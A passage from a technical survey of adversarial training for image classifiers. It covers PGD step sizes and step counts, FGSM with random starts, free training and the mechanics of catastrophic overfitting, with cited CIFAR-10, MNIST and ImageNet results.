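If the total distance kα is shorter than that, some coordinates stop before they reach the face that the gradient points to. Suppose the sign of the gradient never changes. The distance from the start to the target face is then uniform between 0 and 2ε, so the share of coordinates that stop short is

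s = (2ε − kα) / 2ε

This gives (16 − 14)/16, or 12.5%, for the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues (seven steps of 2 at a radius of 8). For their MNIST settings (40 steps of 0.01 at a radius of 0.3), it gives (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6, or one third.

The attack weakens less than these shares suggest, because many of the coordinates that stop short end close to the face. Those that stop short are sε away from it on average. Only a share s of the coordinates stop short, so the average shortfall over all coordinates is s²ε, and the attack achieves a fraction 1 − s² of the largest possible gain in the linearised loss.

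| Attack from a random start | Distance covered | Share that stops short | Fraction of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps of 2, radius 8 | 14 of 16 | 12.5% | 98% |
| 10 steps of 1.6, radius 8 | 16 of 16 | 0% | 100% |
| 40 steps of 0.01, radius 0.3 | 0.4 of 0.6 | 33% | 89% |
| 2 steps of 4, radius 8 | 8 of 16 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 steps of 8, radius 8 | 16 of 16 | 0% | 100% |

This arithmetic assumes an idealised case in which the loss is linear throughout the cube and pixels have room to move in both directions. In a real network, the gradient's sign can change during the attack, and a coordinate that takes one step back needs another step to make up for it.

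The valid pixel range also limits the perturbation, especially on MNIST. A black pixel can only get brighter, so its allowed range is 0.3 wide instead of 0.6. If the code clips the random start to valid values, 40 steps of 0.01 are enough to cross that range. The figure of one third therefore applies only to grey pixels between 0.3 and 0.7, which are rare in MNIST.

Sharma and Chen chose their step size by the same reasoning. For PGD with a random start, they used 40 steps of size 2ε/40 so that every pixel could reach every allowed value. For the version that starts at the clean image, they used a step size of ε/40, which is enough because the distance from the centre of the cube to a face is only ε.

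Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the effect by training a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They used three versions of two-step PGD, with five random seeds for each.

| Two-step attack in training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random start, α = ε/2 | 45.1% |
| Random start, α = ε | 48.1% |
| Clean start, α = ε/2 | 48.4% |

The only version that does not meet the reach condition did worst, by three points. The other two differ from each other by less than their spread across seeds. So adding a random start to an attack with few steps, without increasing the step size, may make training worse. With seven or more steps the problem mostly disappears, because even steps that are slightly too small cover nearly all of the distance.

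The same paper also trained a network only on corners of the cube, by moving every coordinate of the perturbation to −ε or ε after each ten-step attack. The network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, against 50.5% with ordinary PGD, so training depends little on perturbations inside the cube. The benefit came from having several steps to find a good corner. A step size that pushes most coordinates to the faces therefore does no harm by itself, as long as the attack picks the right faces.

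### Steps that are too large

A sign step has the same length however small the gradient is, so PGD with a fixed step size overshoots near a maximum, where gradient ascent would normally slow down.

Suppose the radius is 8 and the loss along one coordinate peaks at a perturbation of 3. The attack starts at −6 and takes seven steps.

| Step size | Position after each step |
|---|---|
| 2 | −4, −2, 0, 2, 4, 2, 4 |
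| 4 | −2, 2, 6, 2, 6, 2, 6 |
| 8 | 2, 8, 0, 8, 0, 8, 0 |
| 16 | 8, −8, 8, −8, 8, −8, 8 |

With a step of 2, the coordinate settles within one unit of the peak, but with a step of 16 it jumps between opposite faces and never comes closer than five units. A step of 2ε or more always lands on a face from any starting point. An attack with such steps therefore visits only corners (apart from coordinates whose gradient is exactly zero), and a gradient computed at a distant point determines each corner. Training uses the final point, so the result also depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. In the last row, the seventh step ends on the better face and an eighth would end on the worse one.

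Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, describe the same behaviour in attacks on trained networks, where fixed steps can stall or oscillate between two points. They draw a new step size for every coordinate at every step, uniformly between 0 and twice the average step size, so that a coordinate doesn't get stuck in a cycle. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released, this lowered accuracy under a 20-step attack from 47.0% to 45.9% with the same amount of computation. With 100 steps, the difference was only 0.1 points (45.3% against 45.2%). On MNIST, random step sizes still gave an accuracy 0.9 points lower after 500 steps.

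Chiang and colleagues suggest using random step sizes in adversarial training as well, but they tested them only against networks that were already trained. The gain of about one point in a 20-step attack may not carry over to training, since the weights adapt to whichever attack is used. The simpler solution is to keep steps small and take enough of them. Setting α to 2ε/k, or slightly more, satisfies the reach condition with the smallest steps for a given k. For seven steps at a radius of 8, this is about 2.3, close to the usual 2.

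### The number of steps

Training with k steps takes k + 1 passes per update, so compute grows almost in proportion to k. In the clearest comparison of how the extra passes affect robustness, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 networks with one, two and ten steps, using five seeds each, for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN. The one-step attack had a random start, the two-step attack started at the clean image with α = ε/2, and the ten-step attack used α = 2ε/10. The table gives robust accuracy against a 50-step attack with ten restarts, at the radius used in training.

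| Steps in training | Passes per update | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 45.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 48.4% | 9.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 11 | 50.0% | 33.2% | 52.1% | 38.3% |

At the standard CIFAR-10 radius, increasing the number of steps from one to two raised robust accuracy by 3.3 points and took one and a half times the compute. Increasing it from two to ten added only 1.6 points and took almost four times the compute. Clean accuracy hardly changed between two and ten steps (82.2% and 81.9%). A group with little compute would reasonably choose two steps here, and could use the compute saved for a larger network or more tuning.

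The other columns show why that choice doesn't generalise. The zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. Two steps prevented it on SVHN at 8/255 but not reliably at the larger radii. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across seeds was 14 points, more than the average, so some runs must have kept a fair amount of robustness while others lost nearly all of it. *ZeroGrad* also reports that two-step training at 16/255 sometimes ends with poor robustness. Up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, all the methods performed about equally well, so extra steps mostly didn't help.

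The number of steps should go up with the radius. The gradient changes more between the centre and the edge of a larger cube, so the attack has to recompute it more often.

Results with two or three steps also vary widely between papers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step network scored 48.4%, while a three-step baseline they cite from the paper on YOPO, a method for reducing the computation needed for adversarial training, scored only 32.5% in an easier test with 20 steps and no restarts. They suggest step size as one explanation. Another group had seen catastrophic overfitting with two steps at the same radius, and the likely causes include the learning-rate schedule and the use of the Adam optimiser in the attack instead of plain sign steps. Such differences have little room to even out in a short attack, so a weak two-step result may only reflect a poor choice of α.

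Evidence on using more than ten steps comes mainly from tests on already trained networks. Increasing the attack from seven steps to 20 lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by 4.2 percentage points, and in the test by Chiang and colleagues, increasing it from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy by another 1.7 points. Seven steps therefore miss some successful perturbations, but each additional step finds fewer new ones.

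These numbers don't measure how much robustness 20-step training would add. The small gain between two and ten steps suggests that it would add only a modest amount at 8/255, while increasing the passes per update from eight to 21. Using more than ten steps is easier to justify at large radii, where the gap between two and ten steps was more than 20 points. But the comparison covers one small architecture and short training runs, and it tests PGD-trained networks with PGD.

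### Starting with weaker attacks

An attack of fixed strength may be wasteful early on, when the network has barely learned to recognise clean images. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* approaches this by measuring how nearly complete each attack is. Its measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), uses the gradient g at the perturbed image and the current perturbation δ:

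FOSC = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) − (g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …)

The first part is the largest value the sum of the terms gᵢδᵢ can reach inside the cube, and the second part is its present value. The difference estimates how much more the attacker could increase the loss if the gradient stayed the same. For example, let the radius be 8 and the gradient (6, −3, 2). At the corner (8, −8, 8) both parts equal 88, so FOSC is zero and no move within the cube would increase the estimated loss. At (8, −3, 8) the second part is 48 + 9 + 16 = 73, so FOSC is 15. All 15 comes from the second coordinate, which could still move five units, each adding 3 to the estimated loss.

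A low FOSC means that the attack has nearly converged, but not necessarily to the worst perturbation, because FOSC is zero at any local maximum. It is also close to zero wherever the gradient is tiny, so a failed attack on a network with gradient masking can appear to have converged. Because FOSC scales with the gradient, the same value can indicate different degrees of convergence for different networks or at different times in training.

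With this measure, the paper found that well-converged perturbations are essential for good robustness late in training, but early on they are unnecessary and can even reduce the final robustness. Its training method therefore raises the required convergence quality gradually, and the paper reports that this improves robustness significantly. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) applies the idea to adapting pretrained models with few examples. It lowers the FOSC threshold as training proceeds, so rough perturbations are enough at the start but must be nearly converged near the end.

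Weak attacks plausibly suffice early in training because ten steps increase the loss little more than one step does. In an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM until catastrophic overfitting set in, around epoch 23. They object to the FOSC schedule because, in the worst case, it requires as much computation as full PGD training. The schedule reduces computation only to a limited extent at the beginning, and the late epochs need the full attack.

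### Stopping soon after the label changes

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) uses a simpler rule, which looks at the predicted label instead of the gradient. Its early-stopped PGD ends the attack on an image once the network misclassifies it. Many implementations allow a few more steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) writes the number of steps for image i as

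tᵢ = min( first step with a wrong label + K, T )

where T is the maximum number of steps and K is the number of extra ones, which it sets to 2. Suppose T is 10. If the label changes at step 3, the attack stops after step 5. If the network gets the clean image wrong to begin with, the attack takes only two steps, and if the label never changes, it takes all ten.

The argument for stopping early is that a full attack can push an image far past the decision boundary, into a region full of examples of another class. The 2020 paper calls this the cross-over mixture problem. The network then has to give different labels to points close together, which can severely reduce its accuracy on clean images. An image pushed just past the boundary is still misclassified, so the network can learn from it, but correcting the error takes a smaller change to the network.

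Early stopping also creates a schedule for the attack length, with no threshold to tune. An untrained network misclassifies most images immediately, so the attacks are short. As the network becomes more robust, more images are still classified correctly at the last step, and the average attack gets longer. Early stopping reduces the number of backward passes if the code removes finished images from the batch, but it saves very little if the code keeps computing gradients for the whole batch until the last image is done.

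The method departs from the min-max objective, since it deliberately trains on perturbations with less than the highest loss it could find. The 2020 paper justifies this with an upper bound on the adversarial risk. The method still conflicts somewhat with the FOSC result that late training needs well-converged perturbations, because early stopping gives the complete attack only to images that the network already handles well. Fragile images, which are common in a dataset like CIFAR-10, get a short attack until the end of training.

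The 2022 paper addresses this by changing the loss instead of the attack. It multiplies the disagreement penalty in TRADES by one minus the probability of the correct label at the perturbed image. A probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.1, and a probability of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.8. The paper also combines this weighting with early-stopped PGD, so that fragile images get a weaker attack and a stronger penalty.

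Leaving early stopping off is safer for a first baseline, because a fixed attack makes it easier to notice bugs and compare results with earlier work. If clean accuracy is too low, early stopping is worth trying afterwards, with a strong test on the final network to measure how much it reduces robustness.

### Suggested settings

The table gives starting values for ℓ∞ training on small colour images such as those in CIFAR-10.

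| Setting | Starting value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 8/255 in both training and testing | Most published results use it; 16/255 cost 22 points of clean accuracy |
| Radius warm-up | None, unless the network predicts one class for everything; then increase linearly over the first third of training | Helps the optimiser get past a poor start |
| Number of steps | 7 to 10 | Ten steps beat two by 1.6 points at 8/255 and by 23 points at 16/255 |
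| Number of steps with little compute | 2, at radii up to about 8/255 | Retains most of the robustness at about a quarter of the cost of ten steps |
| Step size with a random start | 2ε/k or slightly more | Lets every coordinate cross the cube without unnecessary overshooting |
| Step size with a clean start | ε/k or slightly more | The nearest face is only ε away |
| Attack schedule | The same attack throughout | Weaker early attacks may help, but they add settings to tune |

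## Training with a single step from a random start

Ten-step PGD training uses eleven forward-backward passes per weight update and single-step training uses only two, so the same compute allows more than five times as many updates. Plain FGSM training also needs only two passes, but on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 it produces a network that PGD breaks on practically every image. Adding a random start prevents this failure in many runs, though researchers disagree about why.

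### R+FGSM and free training

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, first combined FGSM with a random step, and they designed it as an attack. They had found that after single-step adversarial training the loss curves sharply very close to each image, so the gradient there is a poor guide to the rest of the ball. Their attack, R+FGSM, moves a short distance away before it computes the gradient. If β is the size of the random step, then

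x′ = x + β · r, where each entry of r is randomly −1 or 1

x_adv = x′ + (ε − β) · sign(gradient of the loss at x′)

Together the two steps move a coordinate by at most ε. With a radius of ε = 8 and β = 4, a coordinate ends at 8 or −8 if the random direction agrees with the sign of the gradient, and it returns to 0 if they disagree.

Adding a random step first made the single-step attack much stronger against an ImageNet network that had gone through single-step adversarial training. The network misclassified 22.0% of clean images. At a radius of 16/256, an ordinary single-step attack raised the error rate to only 26.6%, but the same attack after a random step raised it to 64.8%. A two-step attack without the random step reached 58.3%, so a random direction was more useful than the gradient for the first step on this network.

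R+FGSM was much less useful for training. After Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on it for 100 epochs, the network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) kept the repeated attack steps but removed most of the computation they add. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the input with very little extra work, and free training uses both. It updates the weights on the current perturbed images, moves the perturbation by ε times the sign of the input gradient, and clips it to the radius, repeating this m times on each batch. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training.

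The last perturbation from one batch becomes the first for the next, even though the images are different. With m = 8, the first weight update on a batch therefore uses a perturbation made for other images. The remaining seven use perturbations made for the current images, but each is slightly out of date because its gradient was computed with the weights from before the latest update.

On CIFAR-10, free training of a wide network with m = 8 replays of each minibatch took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. The network's robust accuracy under a 20-step attack with ten restarts was 46.3%, slightly above the 45.5% of a PGD-trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released. With m = 2, robust accuracy fell to 33.4%, while clean accuracy rose from 86.0% to 91.5%. Eight replays became a common choice, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast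 adversarial training, also uses eight.

The ImageNet results were less favourable. At a radius of 4/255, two-step PGD training reached 36.3% robust accuracy and free training 31.8%, although PGD training took about three and a half times as long.

### How FGSM-RS works

Wong and colleagues noticed that free training, unlike FGSM training, starts from a non-zero perturbation. They saw little reason why a perturbation made for one batch should suit the next, so they guessed that almost any non-zero start would work. Their method, FGSM-RS, draws a new start uniformly from the whole cube each time. It then follows the PGD training loop with k = 1, taking one sign step of size α using the gradient at the random start, then applying the clips and updating the weights. Unlike R+FGSM, it can start anywhere in the cube and take a sign step of ε or longer.

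The step size determines how much the final perturbation depends on the random start. In the example below, the radius is 8 pixel units and the gradient is positive for all three coordinates.

| Step size α | Start at −7 | Start at −2 | Start at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With a step of 10, every coordinate ends on the side the gradient points to, and 62.5% of them reach the face. A step of 16, or 2ε, always ends at a corner, as plain FGSM does, so the random start only changes where the attack computes the gradient.

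Wong and colleagues compared these variants on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an 18-layer ResNet. They shortened training with two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. One is a cyclic learning rate, which rises linearly from zero to a maximum and falls back to zero. The other is mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. The single-step runs took 30 epochs and the PGD runs 40. They tested the models using PGD-50-10 with a step size of 2/255 and averaged the results over three seeds.

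| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, clean start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, start from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
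| Free training, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked nearly as well as starting from a random one, even though that perturbation was made for different images. This supports their guess about free training.

### Is it as effective as PGD training?

Wong and colleagues describe FGSM-RS as "as effective" as PGD training, but on the fast schedule PGD training reached 50.69% robust accuracy, 4.6 points more than the 46.06% of FGSM-RS. The FGSM-RS result is close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD training in 2017. Their network was larger, but it was trained on a different schedule and tested with a weaker attack (20 steps, no restarts), so its score was a poor measure of what PGD training could achieve by 2020. Shafahi and colleagues had based their claim about free training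 on the same network, and free training was also 4.5 points behind PGD training on the fast schedule.

Other groups found similar gaps on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, for example, found a gap of 4.9 points between one and ten steps. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) gave PGD a longer schedule and stopped it at its best point. On an 18-layer network, PGD reached 51.7% robust accuracy in 166 minutes, while FGSM-RS reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. On a much wider network the scores were 54.1% and 46.4%, so the extra width added 2.4 points with PGD but only 0.3 with FGSM-RS. The exception was CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where FGSM-RS had slightly higher robust accuracy than PGD (27.5% against 26.6%), though its clean accuracy was six points lower.

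The robustness FGSM-RS provides seems to be real. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM-RS networks from 45.1% to 42.8%, and they note that drops of two to three points are common for other defences too. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks at a radius of 0.3 and used a verification method to compute their exact worst-case accuracy at 0.1, which was 96.8% for FGSM-RS and 96.7% for PGD training. Exact verification at 0.3 would have taken too long, so they tested that radius only with PGD, which gave accuracies of 88.8% for FGSM-RS and 89.9% for PGD training.

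FGSM-RS is clearly faster when the goal is a fixed, moderate level of robustness. To reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, it needed 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes, while PGD training needed 10 epochs and 17.5 minutes. Most of the larger speed-up in the paper's summary, from 80 hours to 6 minutes, comes from using a smaller network, a short schedule and mixed precision. These changes cut PGD training time from 4,966 minutes to 69, a factor of 72. Replacing seven steps with one reduced the time by a further factor of less than six.

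The larger problem is reliability. In a sweep over step sizes at a radius of 8/255, robust accuracy rose up to a step of 10/255 and was zero for steps above 11/255, so the best step size is very close to those that fail. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that, with the recommended step of 1.25ε, the random start raised the largest radius at which single-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was zero.

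Even the recommended settings can fail. In *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran FGSM-RS ten times with a radius of 8/255, a step of 10/255 and a conventional learning-rate schedule. The best run reached 46.3%, but the average was 42.1% because many runs failed. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) found that the method was sensitive to the network architecture and often led to gradient masking, with no robustness to attacks that don't use gradients.

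FGSM-RS is therefore a good choice for quick experiments at 8/255 or below, if someone tests the network with a multi-step attack during training. For a final network, PGD's extra four or five points usually justify the added computation.

### Diversity or shorter perturbations?

Wong and colleagues suggest that the random start helps by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes every coordinate by exactly ε, and R+FGSM, with its random step of ε/2, produces only the values −ε, 0 and ε. A network might learn to resist only those values and nothing in between. In support, they found that when they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, more of the successful changes lay between zero and the faces of the cube than on a successfully trained network, where most were near the faces.

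Andriushchenko and Flammarion reject this explanation. They argue that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and that the randomness itself is unimportant. Their argument begins with a calculation of the typical change in a single coordinate. Suppose that its gradient is positive and that it starts at η. After the step and the clip, it is at η + α or at ε, whichever is smaller. Averaging the square of this value over all starts between −ε and ε gives

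mean square change = ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

A negative gradient gives the same result by symmetry. The calculation assumes that a coordinate's starting value doesn't affect the sign of its gradient, which is probably close to true when the gradient depends on thousands of coordinates.

For a radius of 8 and a step of 10, the three terms are 21.3, 50 and −20.8, which add up to 50.5. Averaging the squared changes directly gives the same number. The 62.5% of coordinates that reach the face each have a squared change of 8², or 64. The other 37.5% are spread evenly between 2 and 8, and their average squared change is 28. The weighted average is 0.625 × 64 + 0.375 × 28 = 50.5. The root-mean-square change is the square root of this, about 7.1/255, or 0.89ε.

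| Attack at a radius of 8/255 | Root-mean-square change | Robust accuracy in Wong and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.00% |
| Clean start, step of 8/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.00% |

Length matters because a single-step attack relies on a linear approximation of the loss. If the curvature stays the same, the leading error in that approximation grows with the square of the perturbation's Euclidean length. Reducing the root-mean-square coordinate from 8 to 7.1 lowers the mean square from 64 to 50.5, so the error should fall by about a fifth. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on real networks and found that the linear approximation became more accurate when they set part of an FGSM perturbation to zero, which shortens it without changing the largest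 coordinate.

The table above fits both explanations, because the two attacks that failed produce the longest perturbations and also produce only corners. To separate length from diversity, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran FGSM without a random start, using a step of 7/255, which gives perturbations about as long as those of FGSM-RS. It reached 45.35% robust accuracy. FGSM-RS reached 45.60%, a difference within the variation across seeds, and FGSM with the full step reached 36.35%.

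All three runs used early stopping, which keeps a version of the network from before any collapse. The comparison therefore shows that the shorter step trains an equally robust network, but not how long training can continue without collapse. However, the authors report that FGSM with a reduced step gave robustness well beyond its training radius without early stopping, so the shorter step must have prevented collapse in at least those runs.

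Their other evidence is that PGD training on corners alone lost no robustness. This counts strongly against the idea that training examples must cover the whole cube. It leaves open whether variety helps when the attack has only one step, because a ten-step attack already finds good corners without variety.

Length can't be the whole explanation either. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues changed R+FGSM into FGSM-RS one part at a time, with ten seeds for each version. The third column in the table below shows lengths calculated in a similar way for their settings, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values.

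| Random start | Sign step | Root-mean-square change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ε/2 or ε/2 | ε/2 | 0.71ε | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| −ε/2 or ε/2 | ε | 0.79ε | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Uniform from −ε to ε | ε/2 | 0.66ε | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
| Uniform from −ε to ε | ε | 0.82ε | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

The last version did best, although it should have done worst if length alone decided the outcome. It beat the second version by 60 points, even though the two have almost equal lengths and the same average movement in the direction of the gradient, 0.75ε. The main remaining difference is the variety of the starting points, as Wong and colleagues would expect. However, MNIST is unusual because most of its pixels are black and can move in only one direction, which changes the true lengths.

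Neither explanation easily accounts for a result on ImageNet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that at a radius of 6/255, FGSM-RS collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM training reached 20.6%. FGSM-RS did worse even though the random start made its perturbations both shorter and more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had the compute for only one run of each method, so the difference could be partly chance. But FGSM-RS also did worse at 4/255, where neither method collapsed (27.8% against 30.6%).

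### Recovery and smoothing

Most papers measure robustness once per epoch, but Li and colleagues measured it every ten batches near the end of a 30-epoch run of single-step training. A run that looked successful had collapsed and then recovered within a few batches, while a failed run had collapsed and never recovered. They concluded that the random start works mainly by helping the attack find useful directions again after a collapse, so the network can become robust again.

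They tested this by removing the random start and using ten-step PGD for recovery instead. Whenever robust accuracy on a validation set dropped suddenly, training switched from FGSM to PGD for a few batches. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time, and it was still robust at the end. Without these switches, FGSM-RS collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches, or roughly 38 epochs, on the same schedule. All 25 further runs of FGSM-RS collapsed by epoch 70.

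The experiment shows that single-step training can work without a random start if something else repairs the network, but it doesn't show that repair is a random start's main effect. When Li and colleagues combined PGD repairs with random starts, collapses were much rarer than with repairs alone, so random starts also prevent some collapses. Shorter perturbations could explain how.

Chen and colleagues explain the random start with randomised smoothing, a technique from optimisation. Averaging a function over random points near each input removes some of its sharp bends, so gradient methods can take larger steps. FGSM-RS computes its gradient at one random point, which amounts to a single noisy step on the smoothed loss. Smoothing would then allow a step of 10/255, which would be too long for the original loss. They say that this also covers the length explanation, because a loss that is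 close to linear is also smooth.

They measured how much each training attack raised the loss. Without a random start, the attack eventually produced images with a lower loss than the clean ones. With a random start, the increase stayed close to that of PGD, apart from occasional failures. They also found that in a network trained with a single-step version of TRADES, the largest curvature of the loss was generally lower at randomly perturbed images than at clean ones.

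That second measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training attack computed its gradients at such random points, which may have smoothed the loss there. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked ordinary networks with no adversarial training. On one of these, adding a random step to a single-step attack raised the network's error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%. So gradients near an image can be more useful to an attack than the gradient at the image itself, even without adversarial training.

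## Catastrophic overfitting: how it shows and what explains it

In catastrophic overfitting, a network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the weak attack it trains on. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a typical case when they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM with a radius of 8/255. Robustness to multi-step attacks collapsed within a single epoch, around epoch 23 of 30.

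| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment (defined below) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the training log, catastrophic overfitting looks like an improvement, because accuracy on the training attack doubles and clean accuracy often rises too. Testing with random noise doesn't reveal the problem either. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained an FGSM-RS network at 16/255 until it collapsed. It then correctly classified 80.8% of clean images, 83.2% of images with only the random start added, 76.6% of FGSM examples and no PGD examples.

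In catastrophic overfitting, the network loses robustness on both training and test images. In robust overfitting, by contrast, robust accuracy falls gradually on test images while it keeps rising on training images.

Catastrophic overfitting also occurs with attacks other than FGSM. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define it as a jump in accuracy under the weak attack used in training as accuracy under a stronger test attack drops. They found it in networks trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear and moves the input just far enough to cross the estimated decision boundary.

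### Label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* described a related effect in 2016, which it called label leaking. Networks trained on single-step examples could classify those examples more accurately than clean images. The attack uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation depends on that label. With only one step, this dependence can be simple enough for the network to learn, allowing it to infer the label from the perturbation.

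In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained three networks with FGSM-RS for 200 epochs. On average, the collapsed networks correctly classified 84.5% of clean test images, 95.1% of FGSM examples and 0.1% of examples from a 50-step PGD attack. When FGSM perturbed only the images that the networks already classified correctly, accuracy was 84.4%.

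FGSM therefore made almost none of the correct answers wrong, and it corrected the answers on nearly 11% of the images, which is about 70% of the networks' mistakes on clean images. These were test images, so the networks can't have memorised the answers, and the extra information must have come from the perturbation.

Label leaking, where accuracy on FGSM examples rises above clean accuracy, is a strong warning sign of collapse, but it doesn't accompany every collapse. In the network of Zhao and colleagues, FGSM accuracy stayed four points below clean accuracy.

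### When it happens

A larger radius makes collapse more likely. The CIFAR-10 limits of 6/255 for plain FGSM and 9/255 for FGSM-RS come from 30-epoch runs on one architecture, and they are lower on some other datasets.

The safe step size also depends on the dataset. *ZeroGrad* reports that FGSM-RS on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255 reached 23.8% robust accuracy with a step of ε, but 0.0% with a step of 1.25ε, which works on CIFAR-10.

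A collapse is more likely in a longer training run. In one 200-epoch run by Kim and colleagues, robustness collapsed at epoch 22, recovered around epoch 45 and was lost permanently soon after epoch 71. On Tiny ImageNet, their FGSM-RS run collapsed after epoch 49. A setting that works for 30 epochs may therefore fail in a run of 100. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the cyclic learning-rate schedule can act like early stopping, because it ends training before some collapses would happen.

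Using a few more attack steps reduces the risk of catastrophic overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. Two-step training is still unreliable at large radii, and free training with eight replays ended at 0% robust accuracy in all five runs on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255.

Near the limit of stable training, whether a run collapses can depend on chance. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, describes a single-step method that collapsed with two of four random seeds. Adding measurement code changed which seeds collapsed, because the code drew random numbers and so changed the ones used in training. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a setting is safe, and a failed run may succeed when repeated with more logging.

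### The loss stops being locally linear

FGSM relies on a gradient that stays nearly constant across the allowed cube, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how constant it is with gradient alignment. For a random offset η, drawn uniformly from the cube, it is

alignment = average of cos( gradient at x, gradient at x + η )

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Before the collapse, the average was 0.95, so the gradient at the clean image was a good guide to the gradient in the rest of the cube. Afterwards it was 0.05. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time, so the single step no longer pointed towards the perturbations that PGD finds.

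This also explains why FGSM training works at first. A ResNet-18 with random weights starts with an alignment of about 0.85. For a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, alignment provably can't be below 0.5 when the numbers of filters and image patches are very large, and the bound is close to 1 at small radii. Training therefore starts in a state where one step is enough, and the weights have to change a lot before a single step fails.

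A very small network, with one layer of four 3×3 filters, collapsed around epoch 6 when trained on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 10/255. One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse.

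A noise-sensitive filter has this effect because the ReLU units that follow it pass a gradient back only if their input is positive. On a clean image, most of the filter's outputs were negative, so most units were off. Adding a little random noise switched nearly half of them on.

Suppose the filter covers 100 patches with equal weight in the output. Two units are on for the clean image, 50 are on for the noisy one, and one is on in both cases. For a single filter on patches that don't overlap, the cosine is the number of shared active units divided by the square root of the product of the two counts:

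1 / √(2 × 50) = 0.1

The two gradients are almost perpendicular, although the images differ only by noise.

This is the most complete mechanism shown for a collapse, but it comes from a toy network. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't identify particular filters responsible for the collapse. However, penalizing low alignment prevented it in their experiments, which suggests that the loss of linearity is part of the cause and not just a by-product.

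It remains unclear why alignment vanishes within one epoch instead of declining gradually. On ImageNet, at radii of 2/255 and 4/255, alignment declined gradually and the networks stayed robust. It also declines slowly in PGD training on CIFAR-10. A gradual decline is therefore normal, and only a sharp drop indicates a collapse.

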